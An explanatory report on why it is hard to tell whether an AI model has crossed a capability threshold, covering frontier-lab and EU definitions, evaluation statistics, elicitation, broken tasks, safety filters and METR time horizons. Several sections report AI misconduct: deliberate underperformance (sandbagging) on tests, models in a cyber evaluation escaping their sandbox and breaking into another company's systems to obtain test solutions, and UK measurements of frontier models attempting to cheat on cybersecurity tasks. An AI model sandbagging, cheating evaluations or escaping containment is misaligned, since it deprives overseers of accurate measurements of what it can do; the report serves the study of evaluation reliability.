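# Why it can stay unclear whether an AI model crossed a capability threshold, and how to judge a forecast about it

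## Capability thresholds, forecasts and the steps from model to verdict

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule or company policy requires an AI developer to take measures such as tightening security or delaying release. A model has crossed the threshold once its capability reaches that level. Developers and outside testers check this by running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, usually a set of tasks each marked pass or fail.

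Companies adopted thresholds before legislatures did. Anthropic, which makes Claude, put its first Responsible Scaling Policy into effect in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes such company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Thresholds appeal partly because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what to do if a model reaches one. But someone has to be able to tell whether a model has reached it, and in 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy worried that evaluations were not mature enough to show this.

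### One threshold from a company, one from a law

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. This wording comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy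 a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

The EU's AI Act defines its threshold much more loosely. A general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", as the European Commission's *Article 51* summarizes it. The article's text, reprinted in law firm activeMind.legal's *Article 51*, leaves the measurement to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The EU threshold is therefore relative and moves when a stronger model appears, while OpenAI's changes only when OpenAI rewrites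 it.

The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) has high impact capabilities. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the accompanying safety code write that they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the systemic-risk duties. Before training begins, a developer can work out how much computation it will use, but it can only forecast how capable the model will be.

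### Why forecast before training

A pre-training forecast is a developer's statement, made before training, of how capable the model will be or how likely it is to cross a threshold. A developer might need one for a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, which requires safeguards while the model is still in development. A company that waits for test results before it starts building those safeguards is already late.

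Anthropic ran into the same difficulty early. It had committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. Its first policy also mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a margin to cover further growth in training between rounds of tests. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict that buffer with its techniques, and that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

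Forecasters do have one good instrument, but it covers only the first stage of training. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw language model compresses text, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that loss does not depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Thresholds for hacking or AI research concern just the sort of skill that the later stage builds. (A forecast can even do the work of a verdict: Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic declared an AI research threshold met on the strength of what it expected from future models.)

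In an invented example, a policy sets a threshold at a true success rate of 50% on a certain kind of task. The true success rate is the share of all such tasks that the model would pass at its full ability. Before training, a developer gives a 20% chance that its next model will reach the threshold. The evaluation uses a sample of 50 such tasks, and the trained model passes 23 of them (46%), two fewer than half. Nobody observes the true success rate, only the result on the sample.

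### From the named ability to the decision

Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it gets in, so they have to use a substitute test for the ability that the threshold names. In cybersecurity, the usual substitute is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must retrieve a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that such exercises reflect only limited aspects of real cyber threats.

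How much can hang on the choice of stand-in is plainest in biology. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington research institute, describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It sets beside this a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. A developer who had picked protocol writing as its test might have reported a crossing, and one who had picked bench work might have reported none. (The laboratory result does not exclude a modest effect, either. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a negative finding may reflect the design of the study or statistical noise.)

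Next, testers have to get the model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing power or further training. This step is called elicitation, and it is easy to do incompletely. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in steps), though it thought the risk of a substantial shortfall in elicitation was low. Refusals can also hide ability, since a model that declines a dangerous question scores the same zero as a model that cannot answer it. Some developers therefore keep versions with weaker safety restrictions, only for testing.

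Evaluators then have to turn the results into a capability level. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, sets out one method. It recommends running each evaluation several times, grouping the evaluations by difficulty and plotting the success rate at each level. The curve typically starts near 100% and falls to near zero. Irregular fixes a success rate in advance, for instance 10%, and takes the difficulty at which the curve crosses it as the model's capability level. If all 50 of the invented model's tasks are equally difficult, its score of 46% means that it has that level of capability under a 10% cut-off but not under a 50% cut-off. The appropriate cut-off depends on the harm being considered. For example, an attacker who can easily retry may need only one success in ten attempts.

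According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company tests models against performance levels it chose beforehand as signs that a model *may* have reached a threshold. Some of these tests can help rule out a crossing, but a pass does not establish one. OpenAI then adds evidence from expert red-teamers (people who probe a model by attacking it or trying to misuse it), consultations and outside evaluators, and reaches "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". No formula converts a score into a verdict, and two careful people could disagree about the same 23 passes.

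### What goes into a score

A simple model helps to keep track of what can go wrong:

$$S = C - G - U + I + \varepsilon$$

Here S is the recorded score and C is the model's true capability on the kind of task tested. G is the elicitation gap, the additional capability that testers could have drawn out with more effort. U is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. I is inflation, the points the model gained because test tasks had leaked into its training data, because it cheated, or because the marking accepted wrong answers. The term ε is chance, which can raise or lower the score. The formula is only a way to keep track of these factors. They can interact, and a single score is not enough to separate them.

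Suppose the recorded score is 46%, and neither low effort nor luck affected it. Suppose also that leaked tasks added 2 percentage points and better prompting would have added 8 (these numbers are invented). Then C is 46 + 8 − 2 = 52%, and the model has crossed the threshold. If better prompting would have added only 3 points, the same recorded score gives a C of 47%, and the model has not crossed it.

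The gap and the sandbagging term are never negative, so both can only lower a score. A low score may reflect a weak model, inadequate testing or sandbagging, so it is weak evidence of low ability. A high score is better evidence of high ability, provided that testers have ruled out inflation. OpenAI's policy reflects this asymmetry by treating a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use.

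Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn the idea of a lower bound into a formal model. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take as their estimate the most severe level at which any test catches the model. Let the model's true level be $y_t$, the threshold $y^*$, and $r(u)$ the sensitivity of the tests at level $u$. The chance of missing a crossing is then

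$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If sensitivity is a constant 2 per unit of severity (an illustrative number), testers miss a model two units past the threshold about 2% of the time, a model half a unit past it 37% of the time, and a model a tenth of a unit past it 82% of the time. Tests therefore mostly miss narrow crossings, which are the ones people will argue about. More sensitive tests help only if the sensitivity is just above the threshold.

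The formula doesn't account for inflated scores, because Bova and colleagues assume that a model always fails tests above its true level. Events in July 2026 show how that assumption can fail. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained test solutions that helped them cheat. Any marks gained that way overstate how well the models could do the set tasks. But the break-in is itself very direct evidence of hacking ability, so an inflated score doesn't show that a model is weak.

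A more basic objection to the equation is that C may not be a quantity at all. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every existing measure of AI capability tracks something related to capability but clearly not identical to it, so true capability can look like a distorted version of what testers measured. This objection applies to the AI Act's "high impact capabilities" but not to the invented example, whose threshold is defined as a success rate on a kind of task.

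### Unknown, undefined and unstable crossings

People may mean quite different things when they say it is unclear whether a model crossed a threshold, and the remedies have little in common.

A threshold may be clear enough that the model definitely falls on one side of it, while the measurement is too coarse to show which side. This is the obvious worry with 23 passes out of 50, and more tasks would ease it, but more tasks are not always enough. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

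The threshold may also be too loosely defined for any amount of testing to settle whether a model crossed it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the AI research threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole or doubling researchers' productivity, and a model might well do the second long before the first. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded the text to specify progress in capabilities. The top cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's framework refers to "a tool-augmented model" without listing the tools. Similarly, the invented threshold of 50% doesn't specify whether the model gets one attempt at each task or ten, or whether it has web access. The elicitation gap also depends on how much further effort is assumed, so C has no single value for a test to estimate until someone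 specifies that amount.

Finally, whether a model crosses a threshold may change as the tools around it improve. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may fail an assessment with today's tools and pass the same assessment with tools released later. Recital 111 of the AI Act similarly says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Some developers respond by leaving a margin for better techniques, or by treating a test result as valid only for a limited time. Suppose that eight months after release, outside programmers write a better scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps), and the invented model, with its parameters unchanged, now passes 31 of the 50 tasks. The developer had put the chance of a crossing at 20%. Whether the later score bears on that forecast depends on whether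 the developer had named a date and whose tools it had in mind.

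## How chance and test settings move a score

The invented model passed 23 of its 50 tasks against a threshold of 50%, and bad luck alone could explain the two missing passes. To see how much luck matters, count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. If the model's true success rate is p, the result of a single task has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has a variance n times smaller. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a score and the true rate:

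$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{50}} \approx 0.070$$

The score is therefore 46%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The standard error also gives a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from about 32% to 60%, with the threshold well inside it. A model with a true success rate of 52%, which is past the threshold, would pass 23 tasks or fewer about a quarter of the time.

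More tasks narrow the interval, but slowly. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting that a model at 46% is not at 50% (this chance is the test's power), and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none. The number of tasks it needs is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}200$$

Halving the gap between a model's true score and the threshold quadruples the number of tasks needed to tell them apart. A model far from the threshold is therefore easy to place, and telling 40% from 50% would take only about 200 tasks. If the model is close to the threshold, the test may need more tasks than anyone has written.

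All of this assumes that the tasks are independent, but test tasks often come in related groups. Suppose the 50 tasks are ten groups of five, each built around one piece of software, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, and the standard error grows by the square root of that, to about 10.5 points. The interval now runs from roughly 26% to 66%, and the 50 tasks carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. Miller measured the effect on real tests that ask several questions about each passage of text. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on one test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but raised it by only a tenth on another, so testers have to calculate the correction from their own results.

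### Running the same tasks again

Repeating tasks takes less work than writing new ones, but it removes only part of the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. Repeating tasks reduces only prediction noise.

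In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of passing varies evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. With 50 such tasks, the standard error is about 7.1 points with one run per task, 5.0 with four, and at least 4.1 no matter how many runs there are. If a model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, rerunning them doesn't reduce the standard error.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, vary between identical runs. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Standard deviations of 1.5 points or more persisted even at temperature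 zero, where a model should in theory repeat itself exactly. On a test of 50 tasks, the same randomness per task would give a standard deviation of nearly 5 points.

Lowering the temperature can also change the performance being measured. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller had advised against adjusting the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason.

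Scores on long tasks vary especially widely between runs because an early step affects everything after it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, includes an expense-claim task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text. With one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The model would be above or below a threshold like the invented one, which leaves the number of attempts open, depending on how attempts are counted.

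Relative thresholds such as the EU's have one statistical advantage, which is that testers can give the new model and the strongest existing one the same tasks and compare their results task by task. This removes some of the chance variation that comes from the choice of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Even then, he estimates that a test needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference.

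### When a model never succeeds

If a model fails all 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean perfect certainty. An exact calculation avoids this. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. So with 95% confidence, the result rules out only success rates above about 5.8%. The true rate could still be 5%, which would give an attacker who tried 20 times about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

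| Independent tasks | Standard error of a 46% score | 95% interval around 46% | Upper bound if no task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0 points | 32% to 60% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 39% to 53% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 42% to 50% | 0.6% |
| 1,200 | 1.4 points | 43% to 49% | 0.25% |

A handful of test runs can easily miss a behavior that happens fairly often. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the strongest AI agent tested did irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task and completed the task properly in the other 27. The exact 95% confidence interval for the damage rate is 5.3% to 32.8%. At the observed rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and ten runs would all miss it about 18% of the time.

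When an event is very rare, a clean record hardly helps to show how rare it is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 trials with one that does so once in 2,000. A record of 520 harmless trials is only about 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, and a record with one harmful output in 520 is only about 1.5 times as likely from the less safe one.

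Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the absence of a capability as the claim that needs proof. Their test assumes that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, and rejects that assumption only if the model succeeds too rarely for chance to be a good explanation. With 50 tasks, a threshold of 50% and the usual 5% risk of error, a developer could rule out a crossing only if the model passed 18 tasks or fewer. A model with a true success rate of 46% would score that low about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of scoring that low, a model would need a true rate of about 31%. Applying their tools to published data, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

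Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a way to save trials by checking the results as they come in. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that passes 50% of tasks and wants an 80% chance of clearing one that passes 30%. Each failed task multiplies the evidence for 30% over 50% by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each pass multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the running product reaches 16, the developer stops and rules out the crossing (nine straight failures would be enough). If it falls to about 0.2, the developer stops without ruling out the crossing. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this sequential method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, with the same guarantees. Testing takes longer when the model's pass rate is between 30% and 50%. The developer has to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who can stop whenever the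 tally looks good will clear too many models.

Testing many capabilities at once raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model sits exactly at the threshold on 20 separate capabilities and each test permits a 5% error, that chance is about 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 20 tests, which raises the upper bound on the model's success rate after 50 straight failures from 5.8% to about 11%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns against such strict corrections in studies of whether AI helps people do harm. This advice differs partly because those studies usually assume no effect and look for one, so a stricter test makes a danger harder to notice. A stricter test makes it harder to declare a model safe under Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's approach, which assumes danger and asks for proof of safety.

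*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends that studies have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect worth worrying about. If a study finds no significant difference, the paper recommends following up with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits that the researchers set in advance. The laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant difference, so this second recommendation applies to it.

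#### Whether a finite test can certify an ability

Every calculation so far takes it for granted that a sample of tasks can represent the whole. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out when that is true. It holds for an average success rate over a known mix of tasks, such as the invented threshold, and it holds whatever the model is like inside. If a threshold names several environments (hospital networks, banks and power companies, for instance), and results in one tell you nothing about the others, then the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of environments, m. When the environments overlap, a number of tests of the order of

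$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough. Here ε is the error the tester will accept, δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it, and V measures how badly a single shared pool of tasks covers all the environments. With good overlap V is small, and extra environments cost little.

Certification fails for claims about every input, such as "the model never does this". Wu and colleagues prove this for logical circuits of limited size by hiding a block of exceptions at a random place among the possible inputs. With about a billion inputs (2^30) and a block of 2,001 exceptions, a tester making 134,000 queries would miss the whole block at least three times in four, and would then get the same results as from a model with no exceptions. They expect, without proving it, that something similar applies to neural networks. The result describes the worst case, and some functions are easier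 to check. Wu and colleagues give the example of a family of simple functions in which any mistaken one is wrong on half of all inputs, so random checks quickly expose it. A tester who claims that a model *cannot* do something needs some reason like this to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

### Prompts and dates

Chance would affect scores even if testers could keep everything else constant, which they rarely can. In 2023, the wording and layout of prompts could change a result drastically. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting, not the meaning, of prompts that contained a few worked examples. The accuracy of one open model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by as much as 76 points between formats, and a format that helped one model did not reliably help another.

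Recent models' scores are steadier, at least on some tests. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave 1,037 questions from past American law school admission tests to eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Each model saw the questions with a bare request, with detailed coaching, and with an order to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, an equivalence test put every difference between prompts within 2 points, but these models were so close to the maximum score that a better prompt had little room to help. Ku could not establish equivalence for two much smaller models that scored around 60%. One of them scored from 53% to 70% on a 77-question test, depending on the prompt, but the spread shrank to 1.5 points on the 1,037 questions, which shows why sample size matters. Switching off the reasoning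 phase had a larger effect than any prompt, lowering the strongest models' accuracy by up to 8 points.

Some settings change without the tester knowing. Companies often insert the current date into hidden instructions that the model reads before the user's question. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) varied only this date, running nine open models with every day of 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst day reached 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on mathematics problems, where the model writes a longer answer and a small early difference can grow. For GPT-5.1, which they tested over one week, the gap was up to 4 points.

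The gap between the best and worst of 365 dates exaggerates how much the date usually affects a score. For one small model, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of its average score, about the same as the effect of shuffling the answer options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that was reliably good or bad, so the date acts as another source of chance. A tester who controls the hidden instructions can remove the date or keep it constant, but someone who uses a model through a company's servers may not be able to.

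### Computers, time limits and marking

In an agent test, the model works on a computer whose resource limits affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes six trials of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with the same Claude model and scaffold. The trials differed only in how much memory and processing power each task could use. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure faults, such as the system shutting down a task after a brief jump in memory use. Without limits, the figure was 0.5%, and the model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

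Two separate effects make up those 6 points. Tripling the recommended resources cut the faults to 2.1% but changed scores by no more than chance could explain, since most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Adding resources beyond that raised scores by almost 4 points while faults fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The extra memory let the model use methods it could not use before, such as installing large software libraries. It is debatable whether those points belong in the score. A well-funded attacker would not work under tight memory limits, so a threshold for cyberattacks should probably count them, but the company policies quoted so far do not specify a memory budget.

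SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and giving the model five times as much raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but it has not measured this. It recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences under 3 points unless the testers document and match their set-ups.

Faulty tasks can distort a score more than tight limits do. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine relied on outside software that had since changed, and eight gave too few resources for at least one valid solution. In others, the instructions contradicted the tests. For example, one task asked for one database language when its tests expected another. After the repairs, the score of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, rose by 12.1%. Some tasks that no model had solved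 turned out to be solvable, and no task remained unsolved. Version 4.0 later gave every task eight hours, a limit that the strongest models rarely or never reach.

Sometimes part of a test doesn't run. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. Each model's full score could lie anywhere in a range 4.6 percentage points wide, depending on how it would have done on the other 23 tasks.

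Automatic marking can push a score in either direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter picked out suspicious tasks. AI agents with a human supervisor then reviewed them, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review classed 27.4% of the whole test as broken, and the engineers' review classed 34.1% as broken. Some tasks rejected correct work because their hidden tests required details missing from the instructions, while others accepted incomplete work because their tests checked too little.

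OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The best models pass 80.3% of all the tasks, so even if they solved every sound one, at least 10 percentage points of their score must come from broken tasks. The high scores therefore partly reflect lax marking, lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or remembered solutions. OpenAI uses such tests in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and it has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of this one.

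### Filters between the tester and the model

A company's safety filters can stop a question before the model sees it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected outside tests. Evaluators who used Anthropic's programming interface received a refusal for each blocked question, and could either score it as a failure or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, the older model answered automatically. The Claude Code app recorded the switch in a log separate from the answer, so a tester who didn't check the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

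How a tester counts blocked questions could decide the result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The same choice moved the score on the company's whole index by only 0.22 points, because the filters mostly blocked questions in a few fields. Those fields include biology and cybersecurity, where capability thresholds usually lie and where the refusal rate was close to 100%.

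Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that one filter was designed to weaken the model's answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a test of AI research ability might consist largely of such requests, and the testers would have had no way to tell a weakened answer from the model's best effort. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologized the day after release and said it would make the limits visible. According to Anthropic's revised system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), these safeguards no longer differ in nature from the others.

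According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity because its filters route that work to the older model. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those filters, scores far higher. Testing whether the model has crossed a threshold requires the unfiltered version, which few outsiders can get. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, can have developers' cyber filters switched off because it is a trusted testing partner. Ordinary evaluators can test only the public version, and a developer may adjust the filters between tests.

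### Leaked answers and cheating

Most of the faults described so far tend to hide ability, but leaked answers tend to exaggerate it. A model may have seen a test's tasks during training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Testers can avoid this by using fresh material, as Ku did by including an admission test newer than every model's training data. But an agent with internet access can still find an answer during the test.

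Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, measured how much retrieving existing fixes raised models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro. According to Cursor, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions came from retrieving an existing fix. When Cursor blocked the ways of finding those fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. If Cursor had instead counted every retrieved solution as a failure, Opus would have scored only about 32%, though it could evidently solve most of those tasks without retrieving a fix. Counting suspicious passes as failures can therefore understate ability by more than the leak overstated it, and rerunning the test with the leak closed gives a better estimate. Cutting off the internet may also remove help that a real programmer would have, so the leak could have inflated Opus's score by somewhat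 less than 14 points.

Cheating more broadly means taking a route that the rules exclude. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On two public tests, each category of cheating they found accounted for successes in 0.1% to 0.3% of runs. On an internal test of exploiting software flaws, successful cheating made up 4.8% of runs. They regard all these figures as lower bounds. In the invented evaluation, 4.8% of 50 tasks would be a little over two passes, which is as large as the gap between the score and the threshold.

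In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had attempted it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for the five models, each over 475 runs:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
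| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The standard error of each rate is between 1 and 2 points, so the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance. The difference between the top and bottom of the table probably isn't. An automatic monitor counted the cases and may have missed some. Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

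These are rates of attempts, and an attempt raises a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected its reported scores. Outside testers may not have time for this checking when developers release models quickly. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

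## What happens when a test is too easy: METR's time horizons

Suppose a model passed all 50 tasks in the invented evaluation. The calculation for 50 straight failures, applied to successes instead, would put its success rate above about 94.2%, but only on tasks of that kind. The result wouldn't show how much harder the tasks could get before the model began to fail. A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. A saturated test may still show that a model has crossed a low threshold, but it can't rule out that the model has crossed a higher one.

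METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, covers a very wide range of task difficulty, but by mid-2026 the strongest models had reached the top of that range. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR estimates it would succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the time horizon is not how long the model works.

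### From human working times to a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records the geometric mean of their successful times for each one (an average in which one very slow attempt counts for less). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used a value from an expert instead.

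As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers first choose a scaffold for the model on a separate, smaller set of tasks. They then run the model several times on each test task, usually six or eight, and human reviewers check any run that looks like cheating before they finalize its mark. In March 2026 METR set out the formula that links these passes and failures to human time:

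$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The variable t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A program searches for the h and β that make the recorded results most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times.

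The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate q:

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only about 1 hour 10 minutes. The curve is very shallow, predicting success on 56% of 8-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. A change of a few percentage points in the success rate can therefore move the 50% horizon by many hours.

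METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which treats the existing tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks METR might have written. A program draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task. It fits a new curve to this sample and repeats the procedure many times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Drawing by family accounts for the correlation between related tasks.

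Extra attempts at the same task add little information. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that every attempt at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's kind of curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. This agreement does not seem to come from runs sharing a batch. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) estimated the extra correlation within batches at −0.04, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.09, though its interval for frontier models alone was much wider.

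### Where the tasks run out

METR's published estimates for three Claude models show how uncertain the horizons became:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 6.5 |

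Earlier models had intervals of about a factor of two in each direction, so the upper limit was about four times the lower. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote for METR that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

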